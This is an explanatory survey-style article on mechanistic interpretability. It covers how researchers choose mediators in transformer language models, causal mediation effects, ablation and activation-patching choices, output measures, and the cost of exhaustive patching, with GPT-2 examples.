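# Searching a neural network for the internal parts that cause its behaviour: which methods suit which kind of part

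## What a mediator is and why its type limits the search

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word, computing many thousands of intermediate numbers along the way. A researcher who wants to know why a model prefers "is" to "are" has to find out which of these numbers cause that preference. A *mediator* is an internal part through which the input affects the output. Interpretability researchers borrowed the term from the statistics of cause and effect.

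Mediators range from whole layers of a network to single directions in the space of its activations, and their type determines how researchers can search for them. A researcher can test twelve layers one by one but can't test every direction, because there are infinitely many. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey in *Computational Linguistics*, organises the field around this dependence. Earlier surveys grouped studies by technique, but Mueller and colleagues object that techniques that look very different often operate on the same type of mediator and so share its limits.

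### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each token's position. The stream starts as a vector that represents the token and its place in the text. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it, so later layers read the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

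GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards but still convenient to study. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) lists its dimensions as 12 layers, a residual stream of 768 numbers at each position, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Each layer contains two blocks. The first, the attention block, is the only part of the network that carries information from one position to another. It consists of 12 attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a *query* vector and compares it with the *key* vectors at that position and every earlier one, producing a score for each. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one and uses them to mix the *value* vectors from those positions. After a further multiplication, it adds the mixture to the residual stream at the query's position. In GPT-2 small, the query, key and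 value vectors have 64 numbers each, according to the configuration reprinted in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026).

The second block is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. According to the appendix to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the MLP takes a normalised copy of the residual stream, computes a longer list of hidden values from it (3,072 in GPT-2 small) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each. It then adds a weighted combination of the results to the stream.

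The hidden values are the MLP neurons, though papers define "neuron" differently. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word only for these hidden values, while Mueller and colleagues use it for any coordinate of any activation vector, including the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. The wider definition is more useful for comparing search methods, but counts of neurons usually refer to the MLP.

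After the last layer, the network turns the residual stream at the final position into 50,257 logits, which are raw scores for each token it could produce next. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the probability of each token.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The idea of a mediator is older than transformers. Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then affects recovery both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is the mediator. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that a trial which randomises only the drug cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave general definitions that also hold for nonlinear systems,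 but acknowledged that they are hard to apply to people. To measure the indirect effect on an untreated patient, a doctor would have to withhold the drug and give exactly the dose of aspirin the patient would have taken under treatment. But the doctor would have to give the patient the drug to learn that dose, and the patient would then no longer be untreated.

Neural networks do not have this problem, because a researcher can run the same network on the same prompt repeatedly and set any internal value to anything. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, when they brought the method to language models with neurons and attention heads as the mediators instead of aspirin.

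The definitions need two prompts and one output measure. Let x be the original prompt and x′ a counterfactual prompt, which differs from x in one controlled respect. Let Z be the mediator, Z(x) the value it takes on x, and m(x, z) the output measure when the network runs on x with the mediator set to z. Then:

- total effect = m(x′, Z(x′)) − m(x, Z(x))
- indirect effect = m(x, Z(x′)) − m(x, Z(x))
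- direct effect = m(x′, Z(x)) − m(x, Z(x))

Researchers measure the total effect by changing the prompt and letting the whole network respond. They measure the indirect effect by keeping the original prompt and setting only the mediator to the value it would have under the changed prompt. They measure the direct effect by changing the prompt but holding the mediator at its original value. The total effect doesn't involve a particular mediator, so it can't show which part of the network causes the behaviour. Most searches rank candidate mediators by indirect effect.

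Mueller and colleagues use subject-verb agreement as an example. The original prompt is "The key", the counterfactual prompt is "The keys", and the measure is p(is) − p(are), the probability of "is" minus that of "are". The mediator is one neuron at the noun's position. All the numbers below are invented.

| Prompt | Neuron's value comes from | p(is) | p(are) | p(is) − p(are) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
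| "The key" | "The key" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| "The keys" | "The keys" | 0.08 | 0.43 | −0.35 |
| "The key" | "The keys" | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| "The keys" | "The key" | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 |

The total effect is −0.35 − 0.40 = −0.75. The indirect effect through the neuron is 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25, so giving this one neuron its plural value removes a good part of the preference for "is". The direct effect, which includes everything that bypasses the neuron, is −0.15 − 0.40 = −0.55.

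Each effect here is the value after the replacement minus the value before it, which is also Pearl's convention, so a negative number means that the replacement weakened the preference for "is". The formula in Mueller and colleagues subtracts in the opposite order and would give +0.25 for the same neuron, although the caption to their illustration uses after minus before. Readers comparing papers therefore have to check which convention applies.

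The indirect and direct effects in the example sum to −0.80, but the total effect is −0.75. Pearl showed that in general the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, and that this reduces to a plain sum in linear systems. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) sets out the two ways of splitting the total exactly. In the example, the neuron accounts for −0.25 when the rest of the network runs on "The key", and −0.20 when the rest runs on "The keys". Because transformers have many nonlinear steps, an indirect effect of −0.25 out of −0.75 does not mean that the neuron accounts for "a third of the behaviour". The discrepancy can be small in practice. Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total in their study of gender bias in GPT-2,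 a result they called surprising.

The size of an effect also depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. They divided the probability of "he" by that of "she" and reported proportional changes in this ratio. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1, a total effect of roughly 92.6. An effect measured as a change in the difference between the two probabilities can never exceed 2, so effects on the two scales are not comparable.

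### From layers to single directions

The coarsest mediator in common use is the full output of a layer, which is the residual stream at every position after the layer has added its part. It is poorly suited to explaining behaviour because everything the later layers receive passes through it. If a researcher replaces all of it with its value on "The keys", the rest of the network computes exactly what it would have computed on "The keys", so the indirect effect equals the total effect at every one of the 12 layers. The output of a single attention block or MLP avoids this problem because the residual stream carries the remaining information past it. However, finding that a block matters does not identify which part of its output, a vector of 768 numbers per position, causes the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues regard layers and blocks mainly as a way to narrow a search, or as a sufficient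 answer when the aim is to edit a model.

Attention heads are finer units, and they are the natural choice for studying how a model combines information from different places in a text. But each head still outputs a whole vector and can have more than one role. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists roles for notable heads in GPT-2 small. Some heads appear to have a single role, such as one in the first layer that detects repeated tokens. Another, in the fourth layer, handles both fragments of text about government bodies and phrases about extremes. An experiment that replaces the whole output of such a head changes both roles at once.

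A neuron holds a single number, so it is the finest-grained mediator in the network as built. It can only represent more or less of something.

A mediator can also be an edge, the connection through which one component's output enters another's input. Replacing a head's output changes what every later component receives from that head, whereas replacing the value on one edge changes it for only one recipient. Edges can therefore show the route a signal takes through the network, which a list of important heads cannot.

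A mediator that groups several components can capture effects they produce jointly. If several neurons together represent a plural subject, each alone may have a negligible effect while the group has a large one. Mueller and colleagues call a group of neurons from the same vector a *basis-aligned subspace*. A vector's basis is its set of coordinate axes, one for each neuron, and a mediator is basis-aligned when it consists of whole neurons.

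A direction, by contrast, is a weighted combination of neurons, and a subspace is the space that several such combinations span. An example with two neurons shows why this matters (the numbers are again invented). Suppose the neurons take the values (5, 5) on "The key" and (−2, 4) on "The keys", and the network stores grammatical number as 0.6 × first neuron + 0.8 × second neuron. That combination equals 7 on the singular prompt and 2 on the plural one. A second combination, −0.8 × first + 0.6 × second, stores something unrelated and equals −1 on the singular prompt. To turn the singular into a plural without changing anything else, the researcher moves the pair from (5, 5) to (2, 1). The first combination is then 2, as required, and the second is still −1.

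Swapping whole neurons cannot achieve this. Swapping the first neuron gives (−2, 5), which lowers the first combination only to 2.8 and raises the second from −1 to 4.6. Swapping the second gives (5, 4), which barely changes the first combination. Swapping both copies in the whole plural vector, including everything else it encodes.

The network does not store the weights 0.6 and 0.8 as a separate part. Researchers have to find them, typically by training an additional module on the network's activations, and that module can pick up patterns the network does not use. One such module, the sparse autoencoder, learns a long but finite dictionary of directions, and each direction, called a dictionary feature, serves as a mediator. Another learns a rotation of the activation space that isolates a variable the researcher has hypothesised. Both assume that a concept corresponds to a weighted combination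 of neurons, which is not true of some concepts.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated concepts

Researchers need directions because most neurons do not stand for a single concept. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*, and a large indirect effect for one of them does not show which of its concepts was responsible.

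Elhage and colleagues proposed the leading explanation in 2022, which is that networks store concepts in *superposition*. On this account, a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it assigns each concept a direction and lets the directions overlap. For example, three concepts can fit into two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart, with concept A at (1, 0), concept B at (−0.5, 0.87) and concept C at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation then changes with all three concepts, and the second's with B and C. A later component can still recover each concept by adding the two activations, weighted by that concept's direction. When only B is present, the sums are −0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C, so a cut-off at zero leaves only B. When A and B occur together, each registers at only half strength, so the scheme works as long as few concepts are active at once.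 That is a reasonable assumption for text, because most passages mention only a few of the concepts a network represents.

The axes themselves may also not be meaningful. There is some reason to expect meaningful axes in the MLP's hidden layer, because the fixed curve acts on each neuron separately. Theory suggests that the axes of the residual stream should have no special meaning. Components read from the stream and write to it through weight matrices, so one could rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to match with little change to what the network computes. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* examines evidence that this expectation fails in practice and that individual coordinates do stand out. It provisionally attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates for each coordinate separately, and rules out layer normalisation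 and rounding error. A search over single neurons can therefore succeed even where theory gives no reason to expect it, but the architecture does not guarantee success.

### How many candidates there are

The table counts each component once for all token positions. A researcher who treats each position separately must multiply these counts by the number of tokens in the prompt.

| Type of mediator | Number in GPT-2 small |
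|---|---|
| Layers | 12 |
| Attention and MLP blocks | 24 |
| Attention heads | 144 |
| Edges between heads, MLPs, input and output | 11,611 (32,491 with a head's query, key and value inputs counted apart) |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 |
| Groups of heads | about 2 × 10⁴³ |
| Groups of MLP neurons | about 10¹¹⁰⁹⁷ |
| Subspaces and directions | infinitely many |
| Dictionary features | as many as the researcher decides to train |

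Measuring one indirect effect exactly takes one run of the network per prompt, plus the ordinary run for comparison. Layers, blocks, heads, edges and neurons are finite, and there are few enough to test one at a time, at least in a model this small.

The number of possible groups of heads is also finite, but it is far too large to test them all. Each of the 144 heads can be in or out of a group, which gives 2¹⁴⁴ possibilities, and testing them at a billion runs per second would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years. A search over groups therefore has to skip nearly all the candidates, and it needs a rule for deciding which ones to skip.

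Directions and subspaces form a continuum, so a researcher cannot list every candidate and then narrow the list. The researcher must either search the space with an optimisation procedure or first replace it with a finite dictionary.

Model size shifts the first of these boundaries. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports that Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and 28,672 MLP neurons. That makes 5,120 heads, which is still manageable, but about 2.3 million neurons. Testing every neuron on a hundred prompts would take about 230 million runs of a 70-billion-parameter model. This moves neurons from the testable class towards the intractable one, which is why researchers want estimates that take less compute.

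### What makes a mediator a good one

Mediators should help explain the network's behaviour as well as be easy to search for. Mueller and colleagues propose that an explanation in terms of mediators should be sparse, using as little of the network as possible; general, covering the widest range of inputs; selective, accounting for the behaviour in question and little else; and faithful to what the original model does. They add that the causes must be non-trivial, since otherwise the entire network, taken as a single mediator, would explain everything.

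These criteria trade off against each other. Fine-grained mediators tend to do better on sparsity and selectivity, but they are harder to find and may be less faithful when finding them takes optimisation. Coarse mediators tend to be more general and less selective. Researchers commonly measure faithfulness and, increasingly, sparsity. They rarely test generality because the tests need carefully chosen inputs from outside the original data. They also seldom measure selectivity, because they assume that a sparse and faithful explanation will also be selective. Mueller and colleagues consider this assumption unverified.

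The importance of each criterion depends on the researcher's purpose, and the survey distinguishes three purposes. A researcher who wants to explain a behaviour needs mediators that a person can understand, in addition to the four criteria, and understandability is the hardest to quantify. It matters less for verifying a hypothesis about the mechanism, because the hypothesis already supplies the mediators' meaning. The important criterion then is what Mueller and colleagues call counterfactual faithfulness, which means that the output changes as the hypothesis predicts when the researcher intervenes on the matching part of the network. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions for which the prediction is correct.

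The third purpose is localisation and editing, which means finding where an ability resides in order to change it. The researcher does not need to understand the mediator, and the main test is how well the model performs after the edit. Sparsity and generality still matter, because retraining every parameter could make almost any edit succeed but might cause side effects elsewhere or fail to carry over to new inputs.

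## What to replace an activation with, and what to measure

The indirect effect in the example with "The key" depended on three choices. The new value came from "The keys", the network ran on the original prompt, and the measure was a difference between two probabilities. Other choices may give the same component a high score, a low score or even one with the opposite sign. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value and the direction of patching but not the output measure. It notes that no two of the earlier studies it compares made all six choices the same way.

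### The replacement value

Suppose a neuron takes the value 10 when the subject is singular and 12 when it is plural, and later layers work properly only if the value is near 11. On "The key", the neuron's value is 10. A researcher who wants to test the neuron has six common options for replacing that value.

| Method | New value | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Everything, including what is the same on all prompts |
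| Mean ablation | 11, if half the dataset is plural | What varies across the dataset |
| Resample ablation | 10 or 12, from a random prompt | What varies, but the random prompt's information takes its place |
| Counterfactual patching | 12, from "The keys" | Only what differs between the two prompts |
| Gaussian noise | 10 plus a random amount | More or less, depending on the noise level |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that harms the output least | What varies across the dataset |

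Zero ablation needs neither a second prompt nor a dataset. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, offers it for researchers who have no contrasting pair of prompts. But the neuron in the example never comes near 0, so zeroing it disrupts the later layers and gives it a large score for almost any behaviour, even one that doesn't depend on grammatical number. Zero ablation can also miss a relevant neuron. A neuron that is 0 on singular prompts and 5 on plural ones scores 0 on "The key", because zeroing it doesn't change its value.

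*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) supplements zero ablation for the first of these reasons. In a model that estimates the redshift of galaxies, the study replaced one attention head's output with its output on another galaxy, which had nearly the same redshift but a contrasting value of another property. Over about 1,600 pairs in each direction, the replacement moved the estimate by an average of only 0.0009 one way and 0.0004 the other. The estimates for the paired galaxies typically differed by about 0.035, so there is little evidence that the head causes the difference.

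Mean ablation leaves the constant part of an activation in place. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. The constant part depends on the dataset. If the researcher averages over singular prompts only, the mean is 10 and the ablation removes nothing. Mean ablation over prompts for one task therefore misses components that do the same thing on every prompt. The mean can also be a value the component never takes, such as 11 in this example.

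Replacing an activation with its value from a matched counterfactual prompt lets the researcher isolate one kind of information. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark and the fact about it, whereas patching from an Italian version of the prompt finds those that represent the language. However, the search misses whatever the two prompts share. If the researcher swaps Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in "Angela Merkel is the leader of", the components that establish that the answer is a country have the same activations in both prompts, so they get no score.

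Researchers can use the same property as a control. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches heads from a prompt that follows the same rule as the matched prompt but shares no tokens with it. Any effect that remains must come from information that does not depend on the particular tokens.

Good prompt pairs take work to construct. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) follows the usual method of making the smallest change that removes the relevant cue while keeping the number of tokens the same, so that positions line up. Such pairs may not exist for broad behaviours. Adding Gaussian noise avoids this problem. Causal tracing, a 2022 method for locating stored facts, adds it to the vectors of the words that name the subject. But the amount of information the noise removes is hard to control, and Heimersheim and Nanda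 warn that the model can still recover the right answer at a slightly lower noise level than causal tracing used.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can harm the output. It can delete information that later layers need, or it can insert false information, which they call *spoofing*. Setting the example neuron to 12 does both. The later layers no longer learn from it that the subject is singular, and they also receive a signal for "plural" that may contradict what other components pass on. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the network relies on the component, so Li and Janson look for the constant that keeps the total harm as small as possible:

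a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(x, a), M(x) ) ]

Here M(x) is the network's ordinary output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output with the mediator set to a, L measures the distance between the two, and E averages over the prompts for the task. Gradient descent, starting from the mean, finds an approximate a*. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less harm on average than a*. This includes a randomly drawn value, because its average harm is the average over the possible values, and by definition none of those does less harm than a*.

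Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on indirect object identification, the most studied task in this field. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. They attribute all of the extra loss under the other methods to spoofing, because the optimal value a* carries no more information about the prompt than the other replacement values do. If they are right, most of the loss that earlier studies measured with zero ablation came from inserting a misleading value.

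Optimal ablation also ranked components most similarly to counterfactual patching (a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.590 for zero ablation). This is reassuring for both methods, though they measure different things. Counterfactual patching is only a *partial* ablation in Li and Janson's terms, because the new value still depends on the original prompt. For example, the neuron's value on "The keys" may encode that the sentence is about keys. Optimal ablation removes everything specific to the prompt, so it cannot isolate one kind of information. It also requires training a new constant for every component and task, and its definition doesn't restrict that constant to values the component normally takes.

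### Activations the network never produces by itself

The standard argument for counterfactual patching is that it sets components only to values they actually have for some input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses such values in all its evaluations for this reason. But a value that is normal for one component can still form an abnormal combination with the values of the others.

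Grant, Han and colleagues (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025) prove that patching single neurons can produce activations outside the natural range. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and the network produces (0, 1) on one prompt and (1, 0) on another. Copying only the first neuron's value from the (1, 0) run into the (0, 1) run gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough pairs of prompts, the same happens for any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes.

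Grant and colleagues found that three common interventions also produce unnatural activations in practice: shifting an activation by the mean difference between two classes, replacing it with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping part of it along trained directions. In every case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples are from each other.

Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the interventions are invalid, because a departure from natural activations is harmless if it lies in a direction that later computation ignores. For example, if a weight matrix W maps a change v in the activation h to zero, then W(h + v) equals Wh. A departure is harmful when it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. The output may then change as the researcher predicted, although the network never produces it that way by itself, or the intervention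 may alter behaviour that nobody measured. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim being tested, because a change that leaves the final output intact can still mislead a researcher about an intermediate layer. Grant and colleagues demonstrated the harmful cases in synthetic networks, so it is not yet known how often such cases distort results on language models. As a first remedy, they add a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the departures without loss of accuracy.

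Corrupting prompts with Gaussian noise raised concerns early. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, were the first to systematically compare adding noise with swapping a token for a similar one. In each experiment they corrupted the prompt, then restored components to their original values one at a time, or several layers at a time for MLPs. For indirect object identification (IOI), they used GPT-2 small and 500 prompts, and either replaced the second "John" with "Mary" or added noise to its vector. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

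Noise and swaps picked out different sets of heads. To find out why, Zhang and Nanda looked at the *name movers*, heads that attend to the right name and raise its logit. On the original prompts, these heads placed 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap, the attention pattern was the same but with the two names exchanged, as expected for a valid IOI sentence. Under noise, the heads placed 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally steer the name movers recovered the full logit difference after a swap but only about half of it under noise. The noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information, although Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative.

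In Zhang and Nanda's other tasks, the discrepancy between noise and swaps was unpredictable. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with 145 pairs of prompts, noise gave a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as swaps did. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, swaps gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. When GPT-2 small had to complete a span of years with a later year, the two methods found mostly different heads. Zhang and Nanda recommended swaps wherever a suitable pair of prompts exists.

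### Damaging the original run or restoring the counterfactual one

The indirect effect defined earlier measures how much a counterfactual value damages a run on the original prompt. A researcher can also start from the counterfactual run and restore one mediator to its original value, which gives the effect m(x′, Z(x)) − m(x′, Z(x′)). For the neuron in the "The key" example, damaging gave −0.25 and restoring gives +0.20. Researchers call damaging *noising* and restoring *denoising*, even when the experiment uses no noise. Damaging tests whether the mediator is necessary for the behaviour, and restoring tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

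The two directions can disagree completely. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a circuit in which two components, A and B, feed a third. A and B are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. The third computes either "A or B" or "A and B", and the network answers correctly when the result is 1.

| Run | A, B | A or B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
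| Original prompt, A damaged | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual prompt, A restored | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

With OR, damaging A alone changes nothing because B is still intact, while restoring A alone brings back the answer. With AND, damaging A alone destroys the answer, while restoring A alone changes nothing because B is still 0. The same holds for B, so a search that only damages activations misses both inputs to an OR, and a search that only restores them misses both inputs to an AND.

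Components in sequence often behave like an AND. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Damaging either one breaks the completion. Restoring the head alone does not help, because the word "Peace" is still missing from the counterfactual run. Restoring the neuron alone is enough, because its original value already contains the result of everything upstream. A search that restores activations can therefore find a late component and miss the earlier ones that produced its input.

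Redundant components behave like an OR, and real networks contain them. GPT-2 small has backup name movers, which contribute more when a researcher disables the main ones. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on IOI of damaging each group. The backups scored 0.74 and the main name movers only 0.14, so a ranking by this score would put the backups first. When the researchers also held some later components at their original values, so that these could not compensate, the main name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, with enough redundancy, patching any single part can flip the output while ablating any single part does not.

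In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched for important edges by both damaging and restoring, and used the disagreement between the two searches to classify the edges. An edge found only by damaging belongs to an AND gate, one found only by restoring belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both contributes additively. To check this on IOI in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two edges into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much harm as removing one, removing a single OR edge did little, and removing two additive edges did clearly more harm than removing one. Almost all the OR edges came from components with the same function, as expected if those components are backups for each other.

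If one search keeps many more edges than the other, however, additive edges are misclassified, so Chen and colleagues match the number of edges the two searches keep. Their combined circuits were no more faithful than those from damaging alone, but they were more complete, in that removing a combined circuit from the network hurt performance more. Most circuit searches rely on damage alone, so they may return one of several redundant paths as if it were the only one.

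### The output measure

The simplest measure is the probability of the right answer, but it depends exponentially on the logits. Adding 2 to the logit of "Mary", with the other logits unchanged, can raise its probability from 0.15% to 1.1% or from 15% to 57%. Components add vectors to the residual stream and so tend to shift logits by fixed amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore regard the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", as the more natural unit. Components that raise both names' logits equally don't change this difference, so it also excludes those that only predict that a name comes next.

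A second weakness of probability is that it cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 small contains two *negative name movers*, heads that lower the logit of the right name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second "John" for "Mary", the probability of the original answer fell to 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could then lower it by at most 0.03, and the threshold for detection was a drop of 0.027. One of the two negative heads scored −0.022 and went undetected. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither negative head was detected, though the logit difference still revealed them.

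The choice of measure also changed where facts seemed to be stored. In the factual recall experiment with swaps, the summed effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The claim that a model looks up facts at the subject's last token therefore seems considerably weaker when judged by logit difference.

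The logit difference can mislead too. In a restoring experiment, the counterfactual run usually strongly favours the wrong answer. A patch that just breaks the network pushes all answers towards equal probability, which narrows the gap between the wrong and right answers' logits and looks like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer separately.

KL divergence compares the whole output distribution after an intervention with that of the original run. If P is the original distribution over tokens and Q the one after the intervention, it is the sum over all tokens of P × log(P/Q). It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so intervening on a component can increase it whether that component helps or hurts the behaviour. This suits behaviours with no single pair of answers to contrast. However, KL divergence also increases with changes unrelated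 to the task, such as a shift between "the" and "a" among the unlikely continuations.

Accuracy and rank are riskier for a search because they change only at a threshold. If ten components each contribute a tenth of the margin, either none of them seems to matter or the one that crosses the threshold seems to cause the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda reserve such measures for confirming a finished circuit. For exploration, they advise computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict. Zhang and Nanda also recommended the logit difference, based only on restoring experiments in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

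### How the counterfactual prompt defines the task

In IOI, suppose the researcher changes the giver's name, so the sentence becomes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Both names are still present, but the right answer is now "John". The logit difference compares "Mary" with "John", and to favour the right one the model must work out which name occurs twice.

If the researcher replaces "Mary" with a random name, giving "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the test compares "Mary" with "Alice". A model that raised the logit of every name in its prompt would pass without using the fact that "John" occurs twice. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues point out that the task is now to choose the right name over a random one, which is different from simply producing the right name. They add that the output measure also defines the task. Their benchmark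 fixes the counterfactual for every prompt so that all methods are tested on the same task.

The choice of counterfactual affects which heads a search finds. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", they missed at least two of the three name movers under every measure. When they kept the second "John" and replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones, the logit difference revealed all three name movers and both negative ones, but none of the heads that steer them. They suggest that changing the second "John" traces which name is the answer or where it stands, while random names trace where the model processes the names themselves. Both lists of heads are valid, but a researcher who tries only one counterfactual will mistake part of the mechanism for the whole. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to explore what each component tracks, and a wide range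 of changes to confirm that a circuit is complete.

More recent papers differ on how much results depend on the counterfactual. *CircuitSteer* (2026) varies only the contrasting prompts for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. On one task, when unrelated web text replaced these prompts, the old and new sets of edges had an overlap of only 0.07, but the resulting interventions still changed the model's behaviour in a similar way. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the search failed altogether when the contrasting prompts lacked the multiple-choice format of the originals. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports more stability in ESM-3, a protein model, when it recognises repeated segments. Each kind of counterfactual led to the same core mechanism, and the main difference was how many components the circuit needed to reproduce the model's behaviour.

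## Testing layers, attention heads and neurons one at a time

Layers, attention heads and neurons are separate parts of the network, so a researcher can list them all and measure each one's indirect effect. This method, called exhaustive activation patching, requires no training or approximation, which makes it the natural reference for faster methods. Its weaknesses are that it takes many runs and changes only one component at a time.

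### The procedure and its cost

A search for components that matter on the original prompt goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the original prompt and on the counterfactual prompt, and store all the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the counterfactual run. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered state.
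3. Subtract the original output measure from the new one to get the component's indirect effect on this prompt.
4. Undo the replacement and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next component, until none is left.
5. Do the same for every pair of prompts, average each component's effects, and rank the components by the size of the average.

To restore activations instead of damaging them, the researcher exchanges the roles of the two prompts.

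For each pair of prompts, the search runs the model once per component and twice more to fill the store, so n components and P pairs take P × (n + 2) runs. The table gives approximate totals for 100 pairs of 15-token prompts, using the dimensions of GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-70B given earlier.

| Search | Runs of GPT-2 small | Runs of Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Every head | 14,600 | 512,200 |
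| Every layer at every position | 18,200 | 120,200 |
| Every MLP neuron | 3.7 million | 229 million |
| Every MLP neuron at every position | 55 million | 3.4 billion |

Each run of the larger model also takes more computing. The model has about 600 times as many parameters, and the arithmetic in a run grows roughly in proportion, so searching over its heads takes some 21,000 times as much computing as the same search in GPT-2 small. Layers below the replaced component produce the same results as before, so the researcher can always restart each run from the layer of the replacement, which roughly halves the work. Processing many altered copies of a prompt in one batch shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

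The average in step 5 can hide a component's effects. If a head raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its mean effect is zero. Researchers therefore need to look at the spread of the effects as well as their mean.

### Why a layer search has to vary the position

If the residual stream after a layer is replaced at every position with its values from a counterfactual prompt, the model produces the counterfactual output, because the later layers get no other information about the prompt. Every layer therefore shows the same effect, the total effect, so a search over whole layers can't rank them.

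The tie disappears when the researcher replaces the stream at one position at a time. For example, the next word should be "is" after "The key on the table" and "are" after "The keys on the table". Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at the noun, so replacing the vector there gives the whole total effect and replacing any other vector gives zero. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the vector at "table", so replacing that vector gives the whole effect. These two results follow from the architecture and would hold for any pair of prompts that differ in one token. The results in between are more informative, because the layers at which the effect leaves the noun and appears at "table" are the layers where attention carries grammatical number forward.

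### Gender bias in heads and neurons

Vig and colleagues (2020) searched for the heads and neurons through which GPT-2 associates occupations with gender. They used five versions of the model, from 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters. To test neurons, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 occupations to get 2,873 prompts such as "The nurse said that". Each counterfactual prompt replaced the occupation with a word for the gender opposite to its stereotype, so "nurse" became "man" and "doctor" became "woman". They patched neurons at the position of that word and recorded the proportional change in the ratio between the probabilities of "he" and "she".

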